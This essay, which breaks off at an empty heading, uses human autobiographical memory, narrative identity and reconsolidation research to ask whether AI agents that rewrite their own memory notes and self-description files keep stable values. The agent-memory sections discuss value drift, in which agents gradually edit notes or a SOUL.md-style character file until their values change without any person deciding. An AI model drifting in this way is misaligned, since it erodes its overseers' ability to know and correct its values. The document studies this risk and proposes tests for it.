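# Autobiographical memory, narrative identity and memory reconsolidation as models for AI value stability

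## Human memory, AI agents' notes and the meaning of stable values

Autobiographical memory, a person's memory of their own life, supplies the material for narrative identity, the story a person tells of their past, present and expected future to explain who they are. That story usually includes reasons, such as what the person stood up for and what they would never do again. But recalling an event can leave the memory of it open to change for some hours, until the brain stores it again in a process neuroscientists call reconsolidation. So it is unclear whether going back over the past keeps a person's values steady or slowly revises them. The same question now arises for AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, because many of them keep notes on their work, read the notes in later sessions and rewrite them.

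Suppose an agent is repairing a program. It could finish early by skipping the slow tests, but it runs them, and before the session ends it writes in its notes: "I refused the shortcut because accuracy matters more than speed." The next session has only the notes from the first. The agent reads the sentence and may keep, shorten, reword or delete it. Now suppose an accountant left a job ten years ago because her manager wanted her to sign figures she thought were false. She remembers the meeting and has told the story many times since, to friends and at job interviews.

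Both cases combine an event (a refusal) with a general claim about what matters. Research on memory and research on values treat the event and the claim as different things.

### Kinds of memory

Episodic memory is memory of particular events a person has lived through, while semantic memory is knowledge of facts. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, credits the distinction to the psychologist Endel Tulving and uses Paris as an example. Remembering a trip there is episodic, and remembering that it is the capital of France is semantic. The accountant's memory of the meeting is episodic, and her knowledge that false accounts are illegal is semantic.

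Much of what people know about themselves falls between memories of particular events and general knowledge. Tanguay, Palombo and colleagues (2023), in *The shared and unique neural correlates*, call it personal semantics and give the example "I am adept at yoga", which is personal but isn't tied to a particular occasion. Autobiographical memory includes both episodes and these personal facts. It also includes what *Different Temporal Patterns of Specific and General Autobiographical Memories across the Lifespan*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, describes as general memories, which summarise repeated or extended events, such as a week of vacation.

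It is unclear how sharp the boundaries between kinds of memory are. Tanguay and colleagues scanned the brains of 48 people while they judged statements about general facts, facts about themselves, repeated events and one-off events. All four engaged a common network, and activity rose in that order. But a two-way split between facts and events fitted the scans about as well as this gradient did, so the data do not show which description is right.

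Whether an agent's note counts as episodic memory depends on the definition. Tulving thought of episodic memory as a conscious experience of travelling back in time, and on that definition nobody can say that a text file qualifies. DeChant points to a thinner definition, used by students of animal behaviour, on which episodic memory is memory of what happened, when and where. Scrub jays meet it because they remember what food they hid, when and where. A dated log entry would meet it too. The sentence about the shortcut is a borderline case, since it records what happened but not when or where. If a later session shortens it to "I value accuracy over speed", it no longer records an event, only a personal fact. Developers call this kind of condensing, from event records to general notes, "consolidation", a word neuroscientists use for the process that makes a new memory last.

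### What counts as a value

A value is a lasting standard for what matters, and it guides choices across many situations. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose theory most researchers in the field use, lists six features of values in *Understanding values*. Values are beliefs tied to feelings, they refer to desirable goals, and they apply beyond any one situation. They serve as standards for judging actions and people. Each person ranks them by importance, and their relative importance guides action, because most choices serve one value at the expense of another. The last two features matter most for the agent's note. Almost anyone would agree that accuracy and speed are both good, but in the note, one ranks above the other.

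Schwartz calls values beliefs, but they differ from factual beliefs. "Skipping the tests lets errors through" is a factual belief that better evidence could overturn. An agent that learned the slow tests were redundant might skip them next time and still care about accuracy as much as before, so a change in conduct doesn't necessarily mean a change in values.

Traits are harder to distinguish from values because the same words often describe both. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, give the example of kindness. A person may tend to act kindly (a trait) or hold kindness to be important (a value), and some do one without the other. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, distinguishes them by how people use them. People cite traits to explain what they did ("I resigned because I'm stubborn") and values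 to justify it ("I resigned because the figures were false"). Lake and colleagues also surveyed some 2,900 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be, while the stability of a trait hardly depended on its strength. This is evidence against the view, held by some psychologists, that values are little more than surface expressions of traits.

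Tastes are likes and dislikes of particular things, and psychologists classify them as attitudes. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, mention rollercoasters, which a person can firmly dislike without seeing it as a matter of principle. An agent's preference for short variable names is also a taste.

Schwartz's definition ties values to feeling, and whether language models feel anything is unsettled. A workable definition for machines drops the requirement about experience, as biologists did with the scrub jays, and relies on what the agent does. In this sense, an agent values accuracy over speed if it regularly gives up speed for accuracy across different tasks, including tasks not mentioned in its notes.

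### Three ways for values to be stable

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and measured three kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another, such as whether Jack still cares more about tradition than Jane does. Average-level stability is whether the group as a whole gives a value the same importance as before. Within-person stability is whether one person's values keep the same order of importance.

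These can diverge completely. For example, three people might rate the importance of honesty and achievement from 0 to 10, then do so again ten years later. Everyone rates achievement 4 both times. The table shows two possible results for honesty.

| | Honesty at first | Honesty later, version A | Honesty later, version B | Achievement, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
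| Dan | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

In version A, rank-order stability is perfect. Ben is still above Chloe and Chloe above Dan, so the correlation between the two rankings is 1. But the average has dropped by two points, and Dan, who used to put honesty above achievement, now puts it below. In version B, the average is unchanged and all three people still put honesty first, but Ben and Dan have swapped places. This reverses the order, so the correlation is −1. A researcher who looked only at averages would report no change in version B.

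Rank-order stability needs a population, so it has no meaning for a single agent. *Stick to your role!*, a study of values in language models, avoids this problem by ranking a set of participants in five contexts and averaging the correlations over every pair of contexts. This measures stability across situations, not over months of accumulated notes, and a model could have either kind without the other. For the agent with the shortcut, the relevant measure is stability within one individual, that is, whether accuracy still outranks speed fifty sessions later. But this measure doesn't show how far apart the values are. Ben in version B still ranks honesty first, but its lead has shrunk from five points to one, so a modest temptation might now be enough to outweigh it.

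### The parts of an agent and which of them change

A language model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then train it further to behave as they want, which includes refusing some requests. Any dispositions an agent has before it reads its notes are in the weights.

The context window is the text the model can take in at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the software has loaded. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) to more than 200,000. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window gives a model more working memory but carries nothing over to the next session.

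An agent's memory store is text or data outside the weights that the agent can read later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes one such store, a folder of files that the agent manages with a few commands. "View" returns a file's text, "str_replace" swaps one passage for another, and other commands create, insert, rename and delete. Viewing a file does not change it, which is a problem for the analogy with human recall. The record changes only if the agent or someone else separately writes to it. In practice, such writing is common. For developers whose agents leave cluttered files, Anthropic suggests a prompt asking the model to keep the contents "up-to-date, coherent and organized", which is in effect a standing request for revision. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from fixed logs to stores that agents add to,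 update and prune themselves, and warns that repeated summarising can gradually distort facts.

Developers need not let agents edit their memories freely. DeChant proposed that agents should not be able to edit them at all. Under Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a developer can make a memory store read-only. Where agents can write, a log tracks every change, and earlier versions can be restored.

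A self-description file states an agent's character and aims, and the software loads it into the agent's instructions. The best-known example is SOUL.md, from the open-source agent software OpenClaw. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), SOUL.md enters the instructions at the start of each session with high priority. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* mixes style guidance ("Concise when needed") with rules closer to values, such as keeping private information out of public spaces. It ends by inviting the agent to change it: "This file is yours to evolve." The version in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ends instead with "Don't modify this file. Read only." Someone therefore chooses, in a line of text, whether an agent can rewrite its own stated character.

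Weights normally stay frozen while an agent is in use, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model with 27 billion parameters that adjusts its own weights. In one test, the model had to repair a damaged copy of itself. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) notes in a commentary that the repairs got better with model size.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) compares these parts using a rough score. It multiplies how often a part changes, how strongly it affects later behaviour and how hard its changes are to undo, then divides by how easily people can observe it. The self-description file scores 0.02, because anyone can read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and changeable weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, and the scores are sensitive to them. For memory, Tallam assumed a reversibility of 0.35; with 0.9, which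 a full version history might justify, the score falls to 0.09. Whatever the inputs, the text people can most easily check need not be the part that governs behaviour.

### How memory and values might be connected

A memory can change while the value associated with it stays the same. The accountant may come to place the meeting in spring when it was autumn, or forget the colleague who also objected, and still refuse to sign false figures. *Sameness and the self* reviews evidence that even patients who have lost their episodic memory can often report facts about themselves and describe their own personality, though this is knowledge of traits and so bears on values only indirectly. Likewise, an agent might shorten its note to "Ran all tests", omitting the reason, and still refuse shortcuts because its training disposes it to.

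Values can also change while memories stay intact. The accountant may remember the meeting perfectly and now think she was a prig about it. Steinert describes research by Anat Bardi and others on police recruits, students and people who moved from Poland to Britain. Their values shifted to fit their new lives, most of all among the migrants, who presumably still remembered Poland. Similarly, an agent's note can stay the same word for word while a developer replaces the model that reads it. Tallam writes that a change to weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction". Even with the same weights, a model may stop following its notes. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) argues that memory systems assume a model will follow the notes it retrieves, and that this assumption fails over long sessions.

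Whether a note has been rewritten is therefore weak evidence of whether a value has changed. That leaves three possibilities for what remembering does.

Repetition may make values more stable. Each time the accountant tells her story, she gains another reason to remain the person in it. Similarly, whenever the agent loads its sentence about accuracy, that value is in its context just before its next choice.

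An agent may revise its notes. In a later session, it might reword a note about one exception as "accuracy matters more than speed on important jobs", and in the session after that it would read the exception as settled policy. Enough small edits like this would produce value drift, a change in an agent's values that nobody decided on. The alignment researcher Seth Herd has similarly argued that memory changes an agent's alignment.

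Values may rest mostly on something other than memory. In people, that could be temperament, habit or surroundings, and Hanel and colleagues cite evidence that values have a significant genetic component. In an agent, it would be the weights, and the notes would describe the agent's values but do little to shape them.

The answer may differ between people and machines, and from one value to another. It is easier to test in machines. Nobody can rerun the accountant's last ten years without her memory of the resignation, but an experimenter can start three copies of an agent from the same weights, give one the original note, another an edited note and the third no note, and offer each the same tempting shortcut. If the copy without a note refuses as often as the others, the value was already in the weights.

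## How people build a life story and tie values to it

Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000) argued in *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System* that people construct these memories afresh each time from several kinds of stored knowledge, and that their goals at that moment influence what the memory includes. For example, an accountant asked at a job interview why she left her old firm might describe reading her manager's figures twice and handing them back. Remembering this may feel to her like looking up a record, but on this account she is constructing the memory. If they are right, a person's present aims, and perhaps their values, influence the memories that are supposed to support them.

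### How a cue becomes a memory

Conway and Pleydell-Pearce's model, the self-memory system, organizes knowledge of one's life into three levels. The broadest level consists of lifetime periods, such as "my years at the firm". Each period contains general events, such as month-end meetings. The most specific level consists of event details, which are brief sights, sounds and feelings from particular moments, such as the manager's pen tapping on the page.

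The "working self" is the set of goals active in a person at a given time, together with the mental processes that keep thought and action in line with them. Each goal contains a standard, a way to check how far the person's current situation falls short of it, and plans for changing that gap.

The interviewer's question is too general a cue to match any single moment, so the accountant has to search her memory. According to *The Self and Autobiographical Memory* (Conway, Singer and Tagini, 2004), such searches usually begin at the middle level, with general events. "Meetings with my manager" might come to mind first. Because she wants to seem trustworthy, her working self narrows that to "the time he asked me to sign". This narrower cue activates some stored details, which combine with the general event and the lifetime period to form the memory she experiences. Conway and Loveday (2015)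 give a similar example of an academic whose search moves from "working at university X" to departmental talks and then to something more specific. A cue that closely matches the stored details can bring back a memory without a search, so the tap of a pen might bring back the whole scene without her trying to remember it.

The next evening she tells the story to a friend who is afraid of losing her own job. Her goal is now to reassure her friend, so she may recall her panic about the rent and her relief a month later. Both versions can be true. Memories also influence goals, because what people remember of their lives limits what they can sensibly aim for. Someone who remembers ten years of failed auditions will find it harder to keep aiming for the stage.

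### Accuracy against coherence

The 2004 revision of the model centred on a conflict between correspondence, the demand that a memory match what happened, and coherence, the demand that it fit a stable picture of who one is. Conway and colleagues illustrate correspondence with the example of locking the front door. A person who couldn't remember having just locked it would keep going back and never leave the driveway.

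Which demand matters more depends on how much time has passed. On the evening of the meeting, the accountant needed to know exactly which papers she had left unsigned. Ten years later, she no longer needs that detail. Most episodic memories disappear quickly, and the few that last become attached to general knowledge about the self, where their main function is coherence. Conway and colleagues write that, at that stage, the working self makes memories that support the current self easy to recall and may distort or block those that undermine it. Experiments on how people misremember their own past attitudes test this more directly. But *How stable is the personal past* (Köber and Habermas, 2017) points out that a life story also has to agree with what others remember. The accountant can't easily remember her quiet refusal as a shouting match if she is still friends with the colleague who also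 objected.

In the revised model, Conway and colleagues also included values, placing them in the "conceptual self" along with attitudes, beliefs and ideas of who one might become. People take most of this knowledge from family, friends, school, religion and the stories of their culture. It isn't tied to any particular time or incident, so it can survive amnesia. On this view, the accountant's commitment to honesty is stored separately from her memory of the meeting. The meeting is an example that gives the commitment content and makes it feel like hers.

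But the model doesn't show whether the instance helps maintain the commitment. Conway and colleagues describe the conceptual self and autobiographical knowledge as constraining each other. They give the example of a man who thinks of himself as practical, not intellectual, and remembers his time at university as mostly bad. Those memories might maintain his self-image, or they might come to mind because they fit it.

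### When a life becomes a story

The psychologist Dan McAdams describes narrative identity as one layer of personality, on top of traits and goals. Köber, Schmiedek and Habermas (2015) summarise the idea by saying that people, as authors of their lives, try to bring traits, skills, goals, values and experiences together into one meaningful story. The story is selective, and people almost always tell only pieces of it, when an occasion calls for them. The pieces often follow patterns that McAdams named. In a redemption sequence, something bad leads to something good, as when an accountant loses her salary and finds work she is proud of. In a contamination sequence, something good is spoiled.

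Young children can tell a story about a day at the beach before they can tell one about how they became who they are. Chen, McAnally and Reese (2013), in *Development in the Organization of Episodic Memories in Middle Childhood and Adolescence*, asked 124 New Zealand children aged 8 to 12 to divide their lives into chapters. Some children offered single events, such as a trip to a theme park, and others offered periods, such as "my primary school years", the kind of unit the self-memory system predicts for adults. Periods made up 33% of chapters among the 8- to 10-year-olds and 48% among those aged 11 and 12.

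Chapters put events in order without explaining them. A life story also needs what Tilmann Habermas and Susan Bluck called causal-motivational coherence, which develops later and consists of links showing how events led to one another and to the narrator's present character. *Developing a Life Story* (Pasupathi, Mansour and Brubaker, 2007) describes a study in which German adolescents listed their most important attributes and seven important memories, then wrote a life narrative connecting the two. Explicit causal links between personality and events were more common from middle adolescence on, and only the oldest group wrote about how an experience had changed them. So a twelve-year-old can have firm views about fairness and still have no story about where those views came from. This suggests people can hold something like a value before they have a life story to support it.

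### Linking an event to a value

Pasupathi and colleagues call this kind of link a self-event connection, meaning a relationship that the narrator draws, in a particular telling, between an experience and their sense of self. They found four types in stories from students and other adults, mostly European Americans. They studied the self in general, including talents and fears, and mention values only in passing. Still, the types apply to values fairly easily, and the accountant's resignation shows why the differences between them matter.

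Suppose she says, "I've always put honesty before my career, so when he asked me to sign, I left." This is an "explain" connection. She already held the value, it led her to leave, and the meeting is evidence that she held it.

Or suppose she says, "I used to sign whatever they gave me. That meeting showed me where it led, and honesty has come first ever since." This is a "cause" connection, in which the event produced the value.

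In both versions, the woman goes through the same meeting and now puts honesty first, but the versions differ in what they imply about her past and future. If an old colleague recalls that she approved some dubious expenses the year before she left, that counts against the "explain" version but is consistent with the "cause" version. In the "explain" version, her honesty has never depended on what happened to her, whereas in the "cause" version one bad afternoon reordered her values, so presumably another could too. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas (2018), in *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey*, accordingly class connections that explain actions by stable traits as maintaining stability, and those that explain a change in personality as producing change.

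A "reveal" connection falls between these. The accountant might say the meeting showed her that honesty had mattered to her all along without her knowing it. Pasupathi and colleagues think this disturbs a life story more than a "cause" connection does, because she has to explain why something that was always part of her didn't show when she approved the expenses.

The last type, "dismiss", is for acts that don't fit. One participant described copying from a neighbour during a hard French test at school, then wrote that cheating isn't right, but that it had been years ago, that lots of people do it, and that it wasn't the whole test. The participant admitted the act and kept the value. If the accountant had signed, she might have said she was broke that year and never did it again. Dismissing is probably the clearest way storytelling could stabilise a value, since it stops a person's own conduct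 from counting against that value. It may also be harmful. Two participants dismissed experiences that kept happening to them, and both reported very low well-being, though two people are too few to support a conclusion.

People draw such connections less often than theories of narrative identity might suggest. Of 68 stories about turning points or similar changes, 24 contained one, and 15 of those were "cause" connections. Most stories included a connection only when Pasupathi's team asked students for experiences that contradicted their sense of self (13 of 17, of which 12 were dismissals). In a pilot study, the team went back to 22 people whose stories had contained no connection and asked them directly about one. Twenty said the experience illustrated some stable quality of theirs, and twelve said it had changed how they saw themselves. They may have believed this all along, or the question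 may have led them to make it up on the spot. The pilot can't show which, and the two possibilities have very different implications for whether such links can hold a value steady between tellings.

### How stable life stories are

If life stories keep values stable, the stories should be fairly stable too. The longest study to test this is the MainLife project in Frankfurt, which asked people to tell their whole lives in about 15 to 20 minutes, in 2003, 2007, 2011 and 2015. Participants spoke to a new interviewer each time so that they wouldn't simply update their last telling.

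Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, analysed 561 brief life narratives from 172 people aged 8 to 77. They scored each narrative for agency (self-mastery, achievement and status) and communion (love, friendship, care and belonging). They also scored unfulfilled agency, such as trying and failing to take control, and unfulfilled communion, such as being left out. One narrator, Yasemin, described being bullied after moving to Germany as a child and then deciding to stop being a victim, so her story moves from unfulfilled to fulfilled agency and communion.

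The table gives rank-order stability, as correlations between people's scores at two tellings. An asterisk marks figures that can't be distinguished statistically from zero.

| Interval | People | Agency | Communion | Unfulfilled agency | Unfulfilled communion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (2003) | 105 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 4 years (2003–2007) | 104 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.03* |
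| 4 years (2007–2011) | 145 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 years (2011–2015) | 129 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 8 years (2003–2011) | 99 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19* |
| 8 years (2007–2015) | 131 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 12 years (2003–2015) | 87 | −0.07* | 0.34 | 0.01* | 0.40 |

These correlations are modest, but even over two weeks, when hardly anyone's character or circumstances change, the agency scores correlated at only 0.46. Much of the instability in the longer-term figures must therefore come from variation between any two tellings. A rough correction divides the longer-term correlation by the two-week one, assuming the scores are equally noisy each time. This gives about 0.59 (0.27 ÷ 0.46) for agency from 2003 to 2007 and about 0.52 for communion over twelve years. The correction makes no difference to agency over twelve years, where the correlation is nil.

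The twelve-year row also covers only the four younger groups, who were between 8 and 20 at the start in 2003. Some of them barely had a life story then. The row doesn't show whether a 40-year-old's story stays stable until 52, and the 0.40 correlation for unfulfilled communion is hard to trust because the same people's scores correlated at 0.03 after four years.

Average agency rose until midlife and then declined, while average communion peaked in early adulthood and then fell. Because there was only one group for each of the older ages, Kemper and colleagues can't rule out that the oldest participants had always told their life stories differently.

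Köber and Habermas used the same project to examine whether people keep choosing the same events. Before each telling, participants wrote their seven most important memories on cards. In 2011, people across all six age groups chose 36% of their 2007 memories again and repeated 55% of the segments of their life narratives. These figures are corrected for age, because four new years are a much larger share of a teenager's life than of a pensioner's. Benjamin, at 20, kept one of the seven memories he had picked at 16, while Thomas, at 44, kept three of his.

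Part of this stability comes from the culture rather than the individual. Milestones that most people in a society expect at a certain age, such as starting school or marrying, recurred more often than other events (65% of narrative segments against 52%). Among the younger participants, narratives that explained how the person had developed also kept more of their segments at later tellings, even after Köber and Habermas accounted for age and the time between tellings. This effect didn't appear in the analysis that included older adults. Their explanation for it is that a student who can say how a semester abroad made her confident has no reason to drop her earlier insecurity from the story. If she couldn't explain the change, the insecurity would just contradict who she is now. If so, "cause" connections may preserve the record of old values because the person using them acknowledges that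 her values changed.

McAdams and colleagues had earlier run a shorter follow-up with college students, *Continuity and Change in the Life Story* (2006). The students wrote about ten key scenes from their lives, then did so again after three months and after three years. Köber and Habermas report that the students chose only 22.5% of the same scenes after three months and 17.2% after three years. Most of the turnover happened in the first three months, so it seems to come more from students having far more than ten scenes to choose from than from their lives changing. Asking for a whole life story seems to produce more repetition because the narrator has to start at the beginning and cover the same major events.

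The findings on themes in the students' scenes differed from those on the Frankfurt narratives. Kemper and colleagues report that agency was moderately stable over the three years and communion was not, but another team that followed people for six years found the reverse. It is still unclear which theme is more stable.

People may still remember an event they no longer include in their life story. Camia and Habermas (2020), in *Explaining change in content of life narratives over time*, found that people could remember omitted events when prompted, and that what they included depended on how relevant it was to them at the time of telling. Once the accountant retires, she might stop mentioning the resignation, but she would still know why she left if someone asked.

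### Can people live well without a life story?

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson argued against two ideas that are often held together. The psychological idea is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story, and the ethical idea is that they should, because a good life requires it. Charles Taylor, whom Strawson criticized, had tied the ethical idea to values. Taylor argued that to know what matters to you, you need a sense of where you stand in relation to the good, which requires a sense of how you got there and where you are going.

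Strawson replied that people differ. "Diachronic" people feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. "Episodic" people, including Strawson, don't. They can still have good memories. An Episodic accountant could describe the meeting in detail and know that she was the one who refused, without feeling that her present self had been in that room. She also wouldn't think of the refusal as part of a life story. Strawson held that such people can be loyal, responsible and happy. Their past shapes them as practice shapes a musician's playing, with no need to recall the practice. Strawson also thought that storytelling can do harm, since each retelling risks taking people further from the truth about themselves.

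Strawson's objection most directly threatens Marya Schechtman's view. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Schechtman argued that a person's identity consists in a narrative understanding of their own life. This narrative can be almost entirely implicit, but it has to fit the basic facts, and the person has to be able to explain parts of it when asked, such as why they left a job. In a 2007 reply to Strawson, Schechtman distinguished two things a narrative might do. To be a person among others, it is enough to accept that one's past actions bear on one's present debts and responsibilities, which Strawson's Episodics do. Feeling close to one's past self is a separate matter, and people feel it to different degrees.

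This reply defends the theory by loosening what counts as a story, and Strawson had anticipated it. He pointed out that making coffee also involves doing things in order and with an end in view, and if that counts as narrative, then the claim that people live narratively is true but trivial. The dispute therefore depends on whether some kind of narrative, less than an autobiography but more than a plan for making coffee, helps explain how people live. An ability to give reasons for one's past acts is a plausible candidate. Pasupathi's 22 people fit it rather well, since nearly all of them could supply a connection once someone asked. But this ability explains little about what keeps values steady, because the accountant could give her reasons for refusing even if those reasons alone, and not the story, kept her values steady.

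Research on culture gives Strawson some support. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas collected life narratives from 96 students in provincial Turkey, Istanbul and Frankfurt. Half of the Frankfurt students had Turkish parents. Life narratives were less coherent in Turkey than in Germany. The researchers' explanation is that people have less need of a developmental story where family and social position define them. The difference probably doesn't mean that the students in Turkey were less sure of what mattered to them. In *Getting a life takes time*, Habermas and Reese (2015) argue that stable traits, roles and group memberships can give someone a sense of being the same person, and that the life story becomes important mainly when these change. On that view, Strawson may be right about people whose lives are stable, and the story may matter more to someone who has just quit a job.

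On the other side, Pasupathi and colleagues cite work by Michael Chandler's group, which found that adolescents who had no way of seeing themselves as the same person over time were at higher risk of suicide. That finding is serious, but it concerns adolescents with no sense of continuity at all. Chandler's group found several ways of reasoning about continuity, only some of which were narrative.

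### Why a match between story and values proves little

People's stories tend to match what they care about. Conway and colleagues describe a study in which students who saw more personal growth in their memories of community service gave more weight to goals such as helping others and contributing to the next generation. This might mean that telling their service as a story of growth keeps those goals in place.

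The self-memory system predicts the same result if values shape the story instead. If a student already cares about helping others, her working self brings the moving afternoon at the shelter to mind more readily than the boring ones. When her goals change, the memories she picks will change too. Her story would then closely match her values throughout her life without helping to maintain them.

A third factor could also produce the match. Köber and Habermas note that middle-aged people have long-term commitments to partners, children and work, which keep their surroundings stable and may also steady their self-image. These commitments could steady their values too. An accountant who has spent twenty years among auditors hears every week that figures must be accurate, whether or not she ever tells anyone about the meeting.

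The Frankfurt correlations also don't measure values. Someone who tells a story full of achievements dwells on achievement, but may not rank it above friendship when the two conflict. Kemper and colleagues note that earlier studies found little or no correlation between the agency and communion in people's stories and the agency and communion in their self-descriptions. They also didn't test whether changes in people's motives and goals lead to changes in the themes of their stories. Panel surveys in which people report their values directly are better evidence of how stable values are, but they don't include people's life stories.

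To find out whether a life story helps keep a person's values stable, researchers would have to change the story and leave everything else the same. They could, for instance, ask people who once refused to do something dishonest to write about it several times over a year. Half, chosen at random, would explain the refusal by who they had always been, and the other half would describe only what happened, in order and without giving reasons. If the first group gave up more money to stay honest in a later test, the story would have made a difference. If both groups behaved alike, the match between stories and values would be better explained by people's values shaping the stories they tell, or by surroundings that shape both.

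## What recall does to a stored memory

Whenever the accountant explains why she left her firm, she recalls the meeting, and recalling it might change what her brain has stored. If recall always did that, her memories of the events in her life story would change a little with every telling, even if she never meant to revise them. For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists believed that consolidation happens only once and leaves a memory fixed. The best-known evidence against that view comes from an experiment on rats.

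### A drug given after a reminder

In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. Rats soon learn to freeze at the tone alone. A day later, as *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes, the researchers put the rats in an unfamiliar box and played the tone without the shock, to remind them of it. Immediately afterwards, they infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, into the amygdala, a brain region rats need for this kind of fear. A comparison group received an infusion without the drug. When the tone played again the next day, the rats given the drug froze far less than the others.

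Other groups of rats showed that both the reminder and the timing mattered. Rats that received the drug without first hearing the tone kept their fear, so the drug didn't simply damage the amygdala or erase whatever memories it held. Rats that received the drug six hours after the reminder also kept their fear. A reminder fourteen days after training made the memory as vulnerable to the drug as a reminder after one day.

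The psychologist Merel Kindt, a leading defender of reconsolidation research, notes in *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* (2018) that the treated rats still showed their fear four hours after the reminder but had lost most of it by the next day. If the drug had stopped the rats from recalling the shock, or just made them sluggish, the effect should have appeared within those four hours. The delay suggests that the drug did not affect the active memory but prevented the brain from storing it again.

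An experiment in 1968 had already suggested that recall can make a stored memory vulnerable to disruption. Misanin and colleagues taught rats that a tone meant a shock, so that they stopped licking from a water bottle when they heard it. An electroconvulsive shock to the brain a day later weakened this fear only if the rats had just heard the tone again. According to a chapter in *Neural Plasticity and Memory* (2007), edited by Bermúdez-Rattoni, other researchers at first failed to repeat the result, and most of the field ignored the work that followed. The 2000 experiment attracted more attention partly because neuroscientists already regarded protein production as the basis of consolidation.

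### How a memory might become changeable

The usual explanation has four steps. First, a reminder reactivates the memory. Then, under the right conditions, the connections between neurons that hold the memory become unstable, which neuroscientists call destabilisation. While they are unstable, new information can alter the memory. Finally, the brain makes new proteins that stabilise the connections again, whether or not the memory has changed. Noël (2023), in *A critical perspective on updating drug memories*, says the unstable period lasts minutes to hours and ends no more than six hours after the reminder.

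Recall and destabilisation seem to be separate events. *Examining memory reconsolidation as a mechanism of nitrous oxide's antidepressant action* reports that they depend on different receptors, the proteins through which neurons pick up chemical signals. Recall requires one kind of AMPA receptor, destabilisation requires one kind of NMDA receptor, and restabilisation requires another. So a rat could recall the shock and freeze without the memory becoming unstable.

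The drug's effect on the stored memory is less clear. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which rats seemed to have lost a fear one day after treatment but showed it again after six days. In another, rats given a protein blocker right after training seemed to have forgotten the fear, but they showed it if they got a second dose just before the test. They may have learned the fear in a drugged state and been able to recall it only in that state. This second experiment tested new memories, not recalled ones, but it raises the same doubt about whether rats that seem to forget have lost the memory or can't retrieve it. Gershman and colleagues therefore call the findings "post-retrieval memory modification" instead of "reconsolidation", so that the name doesn't presuppose an explanation.

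### When recall leaves a memory as it was

Recall seems to destabilise a memory mainly when what happens differs from what the memory led one to expect, a difference psychologists call a prediction error. *Neural Plasticity and Memory* describes an experiment by Richard Morris's group in which rats learned to find a platform hidden under water. Some rats found it in the same place for six days. When they swam once more and then received anisomycin, their memory was unharmed. Other rats had to find the platform in a new place each day, so every swim taught them something, and receiving the drug after a swim disrupted their memory.

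Kindt's laboratory found a similar pattern in people. The researchers showed volunteers pictures followed by uncomfortable shocks and measured how strongly they blinked at a sudden loud noise, since people startle more when they are afraid. They used 40 milligrams of propranolol, a common blood-pressure drug that also acts in the amygdala, in place of anisomycin, which is toxic. Volunteers who had received a shock with every picture in training, and received one again at the reminder, kept their fear despite the drug. But when only one of three pictures had come with a shock, a shock at the reminder was partly a surprise, and the drug reduced the fear.

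Too much surprise also seems to protect a memory. In 2014, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt showed people a picture repeatedly and gave them a shock every second time, so they learned to expect no shock the first time and a shock the second. The next day, each person saw the picture without shocks once (no surprise), twice (one surprise) or four times (several surprises), and then took propranolol. A day later, only the people who had seen it twice had lost their fear. Those who had seen it four times were as afraid as those who had seen it once. Apparently they had experienced too many surprises for the old memory to be open to change, but not enough to learn that the picture was now safe. Researchers call this in-between state "limbo".

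With longer exposure, animals begin to learn that the danger has passed, which psychologists call extinction. Pedreira and Maldonado trained crabs to freeze in a place where an object kept passing overhead. They then returned the crabs to that place without the object and gave them a drug that blocks protein production. When the crabs spent five minutes there, the drug weakened the original memory. When they spent an hour there and stopped freezing, the drug weakened the new learning instead, and the old response returned.

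Many researchers also think that old and strong memories resist change. *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in people where new learning after recall damaged memories that were one or seven days old, but not memories that were 28 days old. Kindt replies that such results show only that one particular reminder failed. In mice, for example, longer reminders have made old and strong memories vulnerable. Carneiro, Amorim and colleagues pooled experiments on fear conditioning in animals and found that protein blockers had robust effects after a reminder. Their size depended on when researchers gave the drug and how long the reminder lasted, but not on the memory's age or the strength of training. So the evidence that age or strength limits change is weaker than the evidence that timing does.

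The accountant's memory of the meeting is ten years old, and she has told the story many times without anyone contradicting her. If prediction error matters as much as these experiments suggest, most of those tellings did not change the memory. It would be more likely to change on the evening when her former colleague tells her that she did sign the first page.

### Deciding whether an event is old or new

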